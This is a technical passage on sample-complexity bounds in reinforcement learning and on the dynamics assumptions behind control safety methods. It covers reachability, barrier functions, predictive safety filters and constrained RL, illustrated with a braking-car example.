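A model-free learner has no oracle for P and sees only what happens. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, proved a lower bound for this case. The learner has to estimate the optimal Q-function, which gives the best expected discounted reward after taking action a in state x, to within ε everywhere. For a state of dimension d and a small enough ε, there is always a problem on which it needs at least about

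(1/ε)^(d+2)

observed steps. The bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that first fits a model to the data.

The lower bound on learning comes from a hard example in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the learner does, and the reward is either 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is an unknown Lipschitz function r(x). The optimal Q-function is r(x) plus a constant, so the learner has to estimate r from the observed rewards. About (1/ε)^d cells of width ε cover the space, and estimating the average reward in one cell to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples. The learner therefore needs about (1/ε)^(d+2) transitions in total. For d = 6 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁸ transitions, ignoring constants, which would take a robot recording 50 transitions a second 23 days. For ε = 0.05, it would take 16 years.

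The difficulty in the example comes from the unknown reward. In safety control, the engineer usually writes the failure condition and so knows it, but unknown dynamics can create the same difficulty. Suppose a machine in state x fails on the next step with an unknown probability r(x). Each transition shows only whether the machine failed, so estimating r(x) is the same coin-flipping problem.

This example would be easy if the model were known. An engineer with a formula for r only has left to estimate its average over all states, and about 1/ε² random evaluations are enough for that in any dimension. A correct model therefore saves an exponential amount of work on some problems, but on others, such as those of Chow and Tsitsiklis, planning is exponentially hard even with a perfect model.

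*Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Zhao and Lai, 2023) gives algorithms that reach the learning bound, about 1/ε^(d+2) steps, by keeping most or all of their data. Shah and Xie's own method, which estimates the value at a state by averaging over nearby visited states, needs about 1/ε^(d+3) steps because it discards its data after each round of updates.

Both methods need the system to visit every region often, which the learner may be unable to ensure. Shah and Xie describe a chain of N states in which the system returns to the first state with probability one half at each step, whatever the action. Reaching the thirtieth state takes about a billion steps on average. A simulator that can start from any state avoids this delay.

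For learning, the exponential bound also applies to policies. Regret measures a learner's policies by the total reward they lose over K episodes compared with the best policy. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024) states that on Lipschitz problems no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than K^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the total number of state and control variables. *Stochastic Lipschitz Q-Learning* (Zhu and Dunson, 2019) gives a model-free algorithm that matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. With six state variables and two controls, the average loss per episode shrinks as K^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many episodes.

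### Errors that grow with the horizon

Lipschitz continuity limits how much two nearby states can differ after one step, but it allows the difference to grow at every step. If a small error in the angle of a pole balanced upright grows by 10 per cent per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. If the cost depends on where the pole ends up, the value function can be 117 times as steep as the cost, and a grid needs cells 117 times narrower along each affected axis. With two such axes, it needs nearly 14,000 times as many cells.

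*Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) notes that regret generally depends on a Lipschitz constant of the value function, which grows exponentially with the number of steps H. Maran and colleagues show that regret on Lipschitz problems can also grow exponentially with H, so the weakness is not limited to grids. Good feedback control often shrinks errors, which keeps the value function from becoming steep, but a learner that does not yet know how to balance the pole can't rely on this.

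### Assumptions that remove the exponent

All these bounds assume little more than Lipschitz continuity. Stronger assumptions can reduce the bounds from exponential to polynomial, but then the machine has to satisfy those assumptions.

**Linear dynamics and quadratic cost.** The strongest assumption in common use is that the next state is a linear function of the present state and control, plus noise, and that the cost is quadratic:

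next x = Ax + Bu + w

cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The value function is then also quadratic. With six state variables, it has 21 coefficients plus a constant, and standard matrix methods compute them in polynomial time. Learning is also efficient, because regret over K episodes grows as √K whatever the dimension. Running four times as many episodes therefore halves the average loss per episode.

This problem is simple enough to compare model-based and model-free learning directly. In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2019) first compared ways to estimate the value of a fixed policy. A model-based method that fits A and B and then computes the value needed fewer samples than least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard model-free method, sometimes by at least a factor of the state dimension. They then compared methods that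 search for a good controller and found that, on a simple family of problems, a model-free policy-gradient method needed more samples than the model-based one by several factors of the state and input dimensions.

Counting equations suggests why. With six state variables and two controls, the matrices A and B have 48 entries in total. Without noise, each transition gives six equations for these entries, one per state variable, so eight well-chosen transitions determine the model. The Q-function of a fixed policy has only 36 coefficients, but each transition gives one equation relating them to the cost, so a learner needs 36 transitions.

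Tu and Recht's results hold in the limit of many samples and for particular algorithms, so they do not show that every model-free method must do worse. The gap is also polynomial, which is small compared with the exponential factors above. Still, the model-free methods do worse in this comparison, where the model-based learner has the right form of model.

However, a quadratic cost describes failure poorly. It penalises a car equally for stopping two metres short of its target and for overshooting it by two metres, even if a wall stands one metre beyond the target.

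**Factored dynamics.** In many systems each variable depends on only a few others. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure for learning in problems with finitely many states. Suppose eight state variables have ten cells each, which makes 10⁸ combinations. If the variables fall into four pairs that evolve independently, each pair has only 100 combinations. Earlier methods needed data in proportion to the sum over the pairs, 400. Lu and colleagues use each sample to update several pairs at once, so in favourable cases the data needed is proportional to the size of the largest pair, 100.

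Lu and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for a model-based algorithm and for a model-free version of Q-learning. The model-free algorithm doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, but it still needs to be given some knowledge of the dynamics, namely which variables affect which. They also allow factorisations that are only approximately right, which adds some error to the result. In one of their test cases, energy storage at a wind farm, power demand does not depend on how much the operator generates, but a walking robot has much less independence of this kind to exploit.

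**Smoothness.** If one knows that a function bends gently, samples at a few points say a lot about the values between them. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Projection by Convolution*, assume that each backward step of dynamic programming turns a function with ν well-behaved derivatives into another such function. Their algorithm fits the Q-function with sums of sines and cosines and needs about

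(1/ε)^(2 + d/(ν+1))

samples. With ν = 0 this is the Lipschitz rate. For eight state and control variables together, halving the error then takes 1,024 times as many samples. With ν = 1 it takes 64 times as many, with ν = 3 it takes 16, and with unlimited smoothness only four. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can start from any state and control. Chow and Tsitsiklis expected a similar reduction in planning when higher derivatives are bounded.

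The assumption suits heat flow and slow chemical processes better than collision avoidance. Safety value functions usually have kinks, and a foot striking the ground changes the dynamics abruptly.

**Random grids.** Rust's method drops the regular grid and needs only a finite set of controls. It draws N states at random and replaces the integral over next states with an average over those N. The resulting formula gives the value at any other state directly, so the method needs no interpolation. The expected error falls as 1/√N in every dimension. For n state variables Rust bounds the total work by a constant times

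n⁴ / ((1 − α)⁸ ε⁴)

so that halving ε multiplies the work by 16, whether n is 2 or 20. A deterministic algorithm faces an exponent of 2n on the same class of problems.

The constant can still make the problem hard, because it contains the fourth power of K_p, a number at least as large as the highest value of the transition density. If the present state predicts each of six variables to within a tenth of its range, the density must reach at least 10⁶, so K_p⁴ is at least 10²⁴. The work is polynomial only if K_p does not grow quickly as variables are added.

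*A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”* (Bray, 2022) shows that this condition holds only when nearly all the state variables behave almost like independent, uniformly random numbers. Choosing the random states from a different distribution does not remove the restriction. *Rust’s Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) finds that the number of variables that depend meaningfully on the previous state or action can then grow only as the logarithm of the total number of variables.

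Robots violate this condition badly. A drone's position in a fiftieth of a second depends almost entirely on its current position and velocity. Random grids were designed for economic decisions, such as when to replace a machine or when to retire, and even for those decisions Bray's objection restricts them to problems with very little memory.

### The worst case and a particular robot

A lower bound of this kind shows that some problem in a class is hard, but not which one. The hard problem in Chow and Tsitsiklis's proof is peculiar because its transition density has thousands of tiny bumps, placed exactly where the algorithm did not evaluate it. Nobody has reason to think that a robot arm has such bumps. The bounds on error in the value function also hold only for small enough ε and have unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to calculate how many training steps a given arm needs.

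Problem-specific bounds can be far lower. *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies Lipschitz problems in which the best action in every state beats the others by at least a fixed gap. An algorithm that fully exploits the structure can then achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with time and does not depend on the number of states, provided the range of values does not grow as states are added. Regret can still be large in high dimensions, because the space can contain very many separate regions with different best actions.

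Another refinement replaces the dimension d with the zooming dimension, which measures only the part of the state and control space where actions are nearly optimal. *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024) cites a regret bound of this form. If good behaviour keeps a robot close to a few smooth trajectories, that part may have far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and an adaptive learner can concentrate its data there. The drawback for safety is that a gust of wind can push the robot into states the learner has hardly visited.

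Neural networks can learn to control systems with dozens of state variables, though without any guarantee of accuracy. This is consistent with the theorems, because a network may succeed when the machine's dynamics are smooth or sparsely connected in ways nobody has written down. But the network could still fail in a small region outside the states it visited, just as the two systems in the adversary's example differed despite agreeing on 2,500 queries. To rule out such a region without exponentially many tests, an engineer has to make an assumption about the dynamics and justify it for that machine.

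## What model-based safety methods assume about the dynamics

Every model-based safety method relies on a proof, and a specific step of that proof uses an assumption about the dynamics. If the assumption is false for the machine, that step fails.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes that the engineer knows f and that the disturbance w never leaves the set W. Wang and colleagues also require f to be bounded and Lipschitz continuous in the state, so that a given control signal produces exactly one trajectory.

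The proof is by induction on time steps. If V(x) ≥ 0, then by the recursion some control input u gives V(f(x, u, w)) ≥ 0 for every w in W. The proof assumes that the real next state is f(x, u, w) for some w in W. V is then non-negative at that state too, and the same argument applies to the next step. The proof no longer holds once the machine moves to a state that f does not produce for any w in W.

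A safety filter built on V lets the task controller's action through while the predicted next state has V ≥ 0, and otherwise applies the safest input. Suppose an engineer builds one for the braking car with a deceleration of 8 m/s², so that V = d − v²/16. The filter permits 20 m/s at 25 m, where V is zero, and then brakes fully. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, and it reaches the obstacle at

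√(20² − 2 · 4 · 25) = √200 ≈ 14 m/s

Measuring the state continuously does not help, because the brakes are already fully on by the time the filter can detect that something is wrong. One second into the braking, the car is 7 m away and still moving at 16 m/s, so V has dropped to −9.

Small errors in the modelled dynamics can have larger effects than one might expect. A car that starts braking at speed v from the edge of the computed safe set hits the obstacle at v√(1 − r), where r is the real deceleration divided by the assumed one. If the brakes are 1 per cent weaker than the model assumes, a car that starts braking at 20 m/s hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

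The usual fix is to widen W, as robust safety required for the wet road. If W includes braking as weak as 4 m/s², the filter requires 50 m of clear road at 20 m/s. On a dry road, the car then stops 25 m short of the obstacle. For any given clear distance, the filter also limits the car to 71 per cent of its previous maximum speed, whatever the weather. On ice, where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², which is outside W, it still hits the obstacle at 17 m/s even though the filter started braking 50 m away.

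Some modeling errors are hard to represent as disturbances in W. Suppose a car's brakes are strong but take 0.2 s to engage. To cover this delay, W must include a disturbance that cancels all braking. The recursion allows the worst disturbance at every instant, so in the computation the brakes never engage and no moving car counts as safe. The engineer has to add brake pressure to the state instead, which corrects the model but adds a dimension to the grid.

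### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h takes the place of V, but the engineer writes it down as a formula instead of computing it on a grid. The region where h(x) ≥ 0 must contain no failure states, and at every x in that region h must satisfy

max over u of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the greatest rate at which any available control input can increase h. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, with γ > 0. With this choice, if the controller satisfies the condition, h shrinks no faster than exponentially, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and never becomes negative.

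Wang and colleagues derive the guarantee from Nagumo's theorem, which says that a trajectory cannot leave a closed region if its velocity at every boundary point lies along the boundary or points inward. At the boundary, h = 0 and so α(h) = 0, which reduces the barrier condition to this requirement on the velocity. The proof also needs h to have a non-zero slope at the boundary and the controller to be Lipschitz continuous. It takes the velocity f(x, u) from the model, so if the model is wrong, the real velocity may point outward where the modelled velocity points inward.

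Most barrier filters also assume that the dynamics are affine in the control, meaning that

f(x, u) = f₀(x) + g(x)u

If the dynamics are affine in the input u, the safety condition is linear in u, and finding the permitted input closest to the proposed one is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. The fast computation depends on this assumption, but the safety proof does not. A drone's motion is affine in the thrust of its propellers but not in their speed, because thrust grows with the square of speed. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (2026) drops the restriction by requiring a predicted trajectory to end in a backup set, but it still needs a model to make the prediction.

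The braking car is affine in u, and h = d − v²/16 is a valid barrier for it. Its rate of change is −v + vu/8, which full braking makes exactly zero. With γ = 1 per second the filter requires

u ≥ 8(1 − h/v)

At 20 m/s, this permits coasting at 45 m, requires braking at 4 m/s² at 35 m, and requires full braking at 25 m. The driver feels a gradual intervention, whereas the switching filter based on V would do nothing until 25 m and then brake fully.

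That barrier came from the known stopping distance. Without it, the obvious candidate is h = d, which fails because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. At 20 m from the obstacle and 30 m/s, no braking input slows the fall of d at that instant. One standard remedy is to limit speed in proportion to distance. The function h = d − 2.5v works for speeds up to 20 m/s, since full braking makes its rate of change 20 − v, which is never negative in that range. But it requires 50 m at 20 m/s, twice the true stopping distance. The less conservative h = d − v would need 20 m/s² of braking at that speed, more than the car can produce. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) separately treats limited actuators and constraints that the input affects only indirectly, and the car has both difficulties.

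For a more complicated machine, finding h is the hard part. Wang and colleagues report no universal method for constructing it. If the dynamics are polynomial, an optimiser can search among polynomial barriers and prove that the condition holds at every state without using a grid. The search grows with the number of coefficients. A degree-four polynomial has 15 coefficients in two variables, 210 in six and 10,626 in twenty. This growth is much slower than a grid's, though it is steeper for higher degrees. Whatever method is used, the barrier's safe region is often smaller than the largest safe set.

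A wrong model makes the barrier filter fail much as it did the switching one. If the car's real braking is 4 m/s², h falls at v/2 on the boundary even under full braking. The filter intervenes before the boundary, but still too late. At 20 m/s it first intervenes at 45 m, when the car already needs 50 m to stop. A robust barrier adds the worst effect of the disturbance to the condition, which requires more distance, as it did with V. The engineer also has to allow for the computer's cycle time, because the proof assumes that the condition holds continuously. At 20 m/s, a controller that updates every 0.1 s lets the car travel 2 m between checks.

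### Predictive control and predictive safety filters

Model predictive control plans a short sequence of inputs with a model, applies the first, measures the new state and plans again. A predictive safety filter uses the same machinery to check an action that some other controller proposes. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one to sit between a reinforcement learner and the machine, so that any learning algorithm could run behind it. At each step the filter solves

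minimise |u₀ − proposed action|² over u₀, …, u_(T−1)

where the predicted states must follow x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), stay out of the failure set, and end after T steps in a terminal safe set. From any state in the terminal set, a simple known controller can keep the system safe for ever. For the car, standing still in front of the obstacle will do.

The proof builds each new plan from the previous one. At 25 m and 20 m/s, with half-second steps, the plan is five steps of full braking. After the first step, four of those remain, and standing still becomes the fifth. So if a safe plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next. The argument holds only if the terminal set is safe and the car is where the model predicted.

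On the slippery road, the second requirement fails immediately. The model predicts that the car will be at 16 m and 16 m/s after half a second, but it is at 15.5 m and 18 m/s, and stopping from there would take 20 m even according to the model. No plan satisfies the constraints, so the optimiser returns no action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. This problem always has a solution, and it steers the state back towards the region where the original problem can be solved. A cooling system that drifts above its temperature limit can recover this way, but the car still collides even with full braking, which is the best available action.

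If the engineer has a bound on the model's error, the filter can prevent the failure by tightening the constraints. Errors accumulate, so it keeps later predicted states further from failure. If the deceleration can be off by 1 m/s², the predicted position after 2.5 s can be off by 3.1 m and the predicted speed by 2.5 m/s. In an unstable machine such errors grow exponentially, so the plan has to include feedback corrections, or the margins will grow until no allowed states are left.

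The filter needs no grid, but it must solve an optimization problem during operation. With six state variables, two inputs and 20 steps, it solves for 160 unknowns, whereas a six-dimensional grid has about a trillion points. For linear dynamics and linear constraints, the problem is a quadratic program, but Schoellig and colleagues point out that nonlinear dynamics make it non-convex, and a solver may then miss a safe plan that exists. With a horizon of only four half-second steps, the car can slow by at most 16 m/s before the plan ends, so the filter rejects 20 m/s even on an empty road unless the engineer finds a larger terminal set.

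Model predictive shielding, a variant that requires less computation, fixes the backup policy in advance and simulates it from the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the simulated backup stays safe, the controller takes the proposed action. The method needs a simulator but not the simulator's equations, and an error in the simulator has the same effect as an error in the dynamics model f.

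### Barrier certificates for random systems

When the disturbance is random and has no useful bound, a barrier certificate can limit the probability of failure. The engineer looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 throughout the failure set, and satisfies

E[ B(next x) ] ≤ B(x) + c

for every x outside the failure set. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT, where x₀ is the starting state. The expected value of B can rise by at most c per step, and a non-negative quantity whose expected value is 0.1 reaches 1 with probability at most 0.1. (A slightly longer argument covers failures at every step up to T.)

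In the heated-room example, suppose a constant heater setting balances the temperature at 20 °C. Let y be the deviation from 20 °C, with failure when |y| reaches 1 °C. The next deviation is about 0.963y plus noise of standard deviation σ. With B = y², the expected next value of B is 0.927y² + σ², so the condition holds with c = σ². For σ = 0.1 °C, two lines of algebra show that a room starting at 20 °C fails within ten steps with probability at most 0.1, without dividing the temperature range into cells.

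The proof uses the noise distribution to compute the expectation. If σ is really 0.2 °C, the bound becomes 0.4, and for the original room, with σ = 0.316 °C, it is about 1 and gives no guarantee. An open window would also invalidate the proof, because it would cool the room at every step and the noise would no longer average zero. Engineers often estimate σ from records of normal operation, when the window was shut.

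### The assumptions side by side

| Method | Assumed about the dynamics | Also required | Grid over states | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | f known; disturbance always in W | Enough memory for V | Yes | No failure from the largest safe set, up to grid error |
| Control barrier function | f known, or known up to a bounded error; affine in u for a fast filter | A valid barrier | No | No exit from the barrier's region, often smaller than the largest safe set |
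| Predictive control or safety filter | Prediction model with an error bound | A terminal safe set; a solver that finishes in time | No | No failure once a first safe plan exists |
| Barrier certificate for random systems | f and the noise distribution known | A suitable function B | No | Upper limit on the probability of failure |

Barrier functions and predictive control therefore solve the problem of dimension for many machines, and leave the problem of the model where it was.

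Replacing the grid with a neural network still requires a model of the dynamics if the training uses the equations. Dallas and colleagues train a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states of an eight-variable racing car. They add samples from trajectories that only just stay on the track. The resulting filter runs in about 3 ms. The car's equations appear in the training loss, in the computation of those trajectories and in the final quadratic program. These equations contain a friction coefficient, so the filter would be wrong on a wet track for the same reason as the braking filter.

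### Learning the dynamics with an error bound

Engineers who don't trust a model can measure the dynamics instead, but they still need to assume how quickly the dynamics can change between measurements. Suppose an engineer tests the brakes every 10 m along a road and records a deceleration of 8 m/s² each time. If deceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, it is at least 7.5 m/s² midway between tests. If it can change by 1 m/s² per metre, it may be as low as 3 m/s² there. The safe speed between tests therefore depends on this limit on the rate of change, called a Lipschitz constant, which cannot be determined from the readings alone. A two-metre oil patch between tests would violate the limit of 0.1 m/s² per metre without contradicting any measurement.

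Gaussian processes make this kind of reasoning systematic. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives, for each state and input, a predicted next state μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u), which is small near the data and large far from it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use one to learn the difference between a rough prior model and the real machine. They replace the assumption of a correct f by the assumption that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

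|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β · σ(x, u)

for all states and inputs at once. They can prove this for a suitable β if the measurement noise has light tails and the unknown part of f has bounded complexity, in a sense fixed by the type of Gaussian process. Somebody has to supply that bound on complexity, just as somebody had to supply the Lipschitz constant for the road.

The method also requires an initial policy that is safe in some small region and a Lyapunov function F, an energy-like function that is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. If F falls at every step throughout the region F(x) ≤ c, the state stays in that region and converges to the target. The learner collects data only inside the region it has certified so far, which grows as σ shrinks.

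Certifying the region means showing that F falls at infinitely many states. Berkenkamp and colleagues check a finite set of points and demand a stricter inequality there:

highest plausible F(next x) < F(x) − Kτ

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest checked point, and K = L_F L_f(L_π + 1) + L_F, where L_F, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of F, the dynamics and the policy. Kτ covers whatever could change between points. If all three constants are 1, then K = 3, and a certified fall of 0.03 per step requires τ below 0.01. Distance is the sum of the differences along the axes, so the cells must also get narrower as axes are added. For variables scaled to run from 0 to 1, the grid needs 10,000 points in two dimensions and about 7 × 10¹⁴ in six. A neural-network policy with L_π = 100 would raise K to 102, requiring more than a thousand times as many points even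 in two dimensions.

Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this check suffers from the curse of dimensionality, and the amount of data required does too. Their exploration theorem guarantees that the learner will find essentially everything it could safely certify, but the number of measurements needed grows at least in proportion to the number of grid points and inputs in that set.

Their experiment uses a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum never fell. But the theoretical β was so conservative that they set it to 2 instead, which gives a high-probability guarantee at each state separately rather than at all states jointly. The run is therefore good evidence that the algorithm works on a pendulum, though it does not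 test the guarantee as proved.

Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, use neither an initial policy nor a Lyapunov function. Instead, before reinforcement learning starts, they record one transition at every point of a grid over the states. They prove that, if the grid is fine enough, a safe input exists at every state with high probability and the filter can keep the system safe. The proof assumes known Lipschitz constants, noise-free measurements and enough control authority to push the system away from danger at every state.

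For a simulated arm with two joints, and so four state variables, the required grid spacing was 0.174 and the data set had 2,516 transitions. The data set is this small partly because the joint speeds were limited to a range of 0.2 rad/s, barely more than one grid step. At the same spacing, allowing speeds of up to 1 rad/s in either direction would require about 12 speed values per joint instead of about two, and about 36 times as many transitions. Zhao and colleagues name the grid as a limitation. For larger simulated robots, they switched to an approximate Gaussian process that needs no grid, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee.

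Both guarantees need a grid because a Lipschitz constant covers only short gaps between data points or checks, which is also the reason for the lower bounds. The guarantees no longer assume a model, but the number of data points or checks they need again grows exponentially with dimension.

### Learned models without a proved bound

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid the exponential cost by learning much less. They do not model the state at all, only how each safety signal, such as a temperature or a distance, responds to the next action:

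next signal ≈ present signal + g(x) · u

A small neural network supplies the sensitivities g(x). The filter, which they call a safety layer, makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the predicted signal under its limit C. If only one limit is active at a time, there is a formula for the answer:

u = proposed u − λ g(x)

λ = max{ 0, (signal + g(x) · proposed u − C) / |g(x)|² }

Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must not go above 0.9, the action is its velocity, and g = 0.1. A proposed velocity of 1 would take it to 0.95. The formula gives λ = 5 and corrects the velocity to 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9.

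Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. The learner sets a ball's velocity in two of them and a spaceship's thrust in the other two. They trained the sensitivities on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then ran an ordinary model-free learner behind the layer. The learner never left the allowed region in ten repetitions of each task. Penalising it for approaching the walls, the usual alternative, led to many violations. However, the count of zero violations excludes the random episodes, some of which could end by crossing a limit. Dalal and colleagues compare such an ending to an industrial system handing control to a conservative backup controller, so a machine without a backup could not safely collect this data.

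Instead of requiring knowledge of f, the layer assumes that the response to the action is linear, that the action's consequences are short-term, and that the limits include enough margin. The braking car shows how much the layer depends on that margin. Over 0.1 s at 20 m/s the car covers 2 m, and full braking changes that by only 4 cm. A layer that starts correcting at the limit would need 400 m/s² of braking. To be safe, it must start correcting 25 m before the limit, and to choose that margin the designer has to know the stopping distance, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. In the spaceship tasks, a margin of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1 was enough because the ship could turn away within a few steps.

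Nobody has proved a bound on the network's error, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the layer offers no formal guarantee. They also doubt that a linear response is realistic for complex robots. The layer did not reduce violations in their tests.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns more of the dynamics, in the form that barrier filters use. Before the policy starts learning, it trains several neural networks on recorded data. Each network predicts the change of state as f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u, together with a standard deviation σ(x). The filter averages their outputs and subtracts a multiple of σ from the predicted state before it evaluates h. The method needs no grid or known equations, but it assumes that the prediction errors are normally distributed, that the recorded data cover the states the policy will visit, and that someone has supplied h.

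The braking car shows two reasons why the margin is weaker than it looks. First, the filter averages the networks' standard deviations but ignores how far their predictions disagree. If one network predicts 8 m/s² of braking and another 4 m/s², each with σ = 0.2, the average is 6 m/s². Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 5.6 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 36 m at 20 m/s. If the second network is right, the car needs 50 m. Second, the filter subtracts the margin from every state variable, which is cautious for distance but not for speed. Suppose the predicted state is 25 m and 20 m/s, where h = d − v²/16 is zero. With a margin of 1 in each variable, the filter evaluates h at 24 m and 19 m/s and gets +1.4. The true worst case is 24 m and 21 m/s, where h is −3.6. Taking the lowest value of h over the whole interval would fix this second problem.

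When no action satisfies the barrier condition, Narava and colleagues also let the filter relax it with a heavily penalized slack variable. The system then stays in a slightly larger region, where h may be a little below zero. That may be acceptable for a speed limit, but with a wall at d = 0 it means a collision.

As with linear dynamics, far less data is enough if the engineer knows the form of the dynamics and is missing only a few numbers. For the car, nine test stops whose measured decelerations scatter by 0.3 m/s² determine a to within about 0.2 m/s² at 95 per cent confidence. According to Schoellig and colleagues, bounds from such fits are too narrow when the assumed form is wrong. If brakes fade as they heat up, nine stops with cold brakes give a narrow interval around a deceleration that the car cannot reach after braking down a long hill. Data-driven predictive control plans directly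 from recorded trajectories without fitting a model, but its standard form still assumes linear dynamics.

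## How model-free safety methods work and what is proved for them

A model-free learner can use recorded transitions to train a policy that keeps its expected cost within a budget, to estimate the safety value function, or to train a filter that corrects another policy. Theorems exist for each approach, but nearly all of them assume that values are exact or stored in a finite table, and neither assumption holds when a neural network approximates the values.

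### Putting a price on violations

A constrained Markov decision process with budget b asks for a policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J_R and J_C are the expected discounted sums of rewards and costs. The most common solution, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), is Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the constraint with a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of cost:

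max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

Training alternates between two steps. The learner improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward r − λc, and then updates the price:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η(J_C(π) − b) }

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose a car can approach a crossing slowly, with no reward and no risk, or fast, with a reward of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The safety budget allows an average of 0.01 crashes per approach. Under the best policy within this budget, the car drives fast on one approach in ten and so crashes, on average, once in a hundred approaches. This policy uses the whole budget because driving fast less often would reduce the reward.

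In this example, λ settles around 10, where driving fast and driving slowly are equally good. If λ is slightly lower, the best response is always to drive fast, which has a cost of 0.1, so with η = 1, λ rises by 0.09. If λ is slightly higher, the best response is always to drive slowly, and λ falls by 0.01. Training therefore produces about one fast policy for every nine slow ones. The average cost over training is the permitted 0.01, but a user who stops training on a fast policy gets one with ten times that cost.

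With finitely many states and inputs, the constrained problem is a linear programme whose variables are how often each state-input pair occurs. Swapping the maximum and minimum then leaves the answer unchanged, and some multiplier λ gives the constrained optimum. The set of neural-network policies lacks this linear structure, and the learner only has estimates of J_C from sampled episodes, so this result no longer applies.

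Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, limits how far each update may change the policy. If the learner knows the costs exactly and the average change, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most ρ, the new policy exceeds the budget by at most

√(2ρ) · γ · A / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and A is the largest expected change in future cost, at any state, from one step of the new policy. With ρ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the bound is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so here the theorem guarantees nothing.

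A budget of zero would rule out violations, but then the multiplier λ can never fall. Unless the learner finds a policy with exactly zero cost, λ keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the task reward. Zhang and colleagues report that with budgets near zero, the learner often fails to improve or ends with a positive cost. An episode may contain thousands of steps, and its total cost does not show which actions caused the violation.

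They therefore require the expected future cost Q_C(x, u) to be at most 0.1 at every visited state. A certain violation k steps ahead adds γ^k to Q_C. With γ = 0.99, this amount exceeds 0.1 for k up to 229, so in a deterministic system the constraint rules out any violation within 229 steps. In a random system, it still permits a 10 per cent chance of a violation at the next step. The network's output may also break the constraint, so Zhang and colleagues correct it with up to 20 small gradient steps that reduce the learned Q_C. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee for this correction would require the estimate of Q_C to be perfect, and that proving this is hard.

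### Learning the safety value with a discount

The safety value function does not average over violations, but its recursion

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next x) }

can have more than one solution. Take a car at rest 5 m from the obstacle. Its next state is the same state, so the equation reads V = min{5, V}. The right answer is 5, but −3 satisfies the equation as well. A grid solver avoids the wrong solutions by starting from V = l and working downwards. A learner usually starts from arbitrary values, and the recursion may never correct them.

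Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(next x) }

If the car at rest starts with V = −3 and γ = 0.9, successive updates give −2.2, then −1.48, and approach 5, with the error shrinking by a tenth each time. In general, suppose two candidate functions differ by at most e at every state. Their maxima over u also differ by at most e, taking the minimum with l cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γe. Such an update is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to that solution from any starting point.

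For learning, a table or network stores Q(x, u), the value of applying u now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. After each observed transition, the learner moves Q(x, u) a little way towards

(1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(next x, u′) }

This calculation needs the margin and the observed next state, but not f. With finitely many states and inputs, Q-learning converges to the discounted solution if the learner tries every input in every state infinitely often and reduces its step size at a suitable rate.

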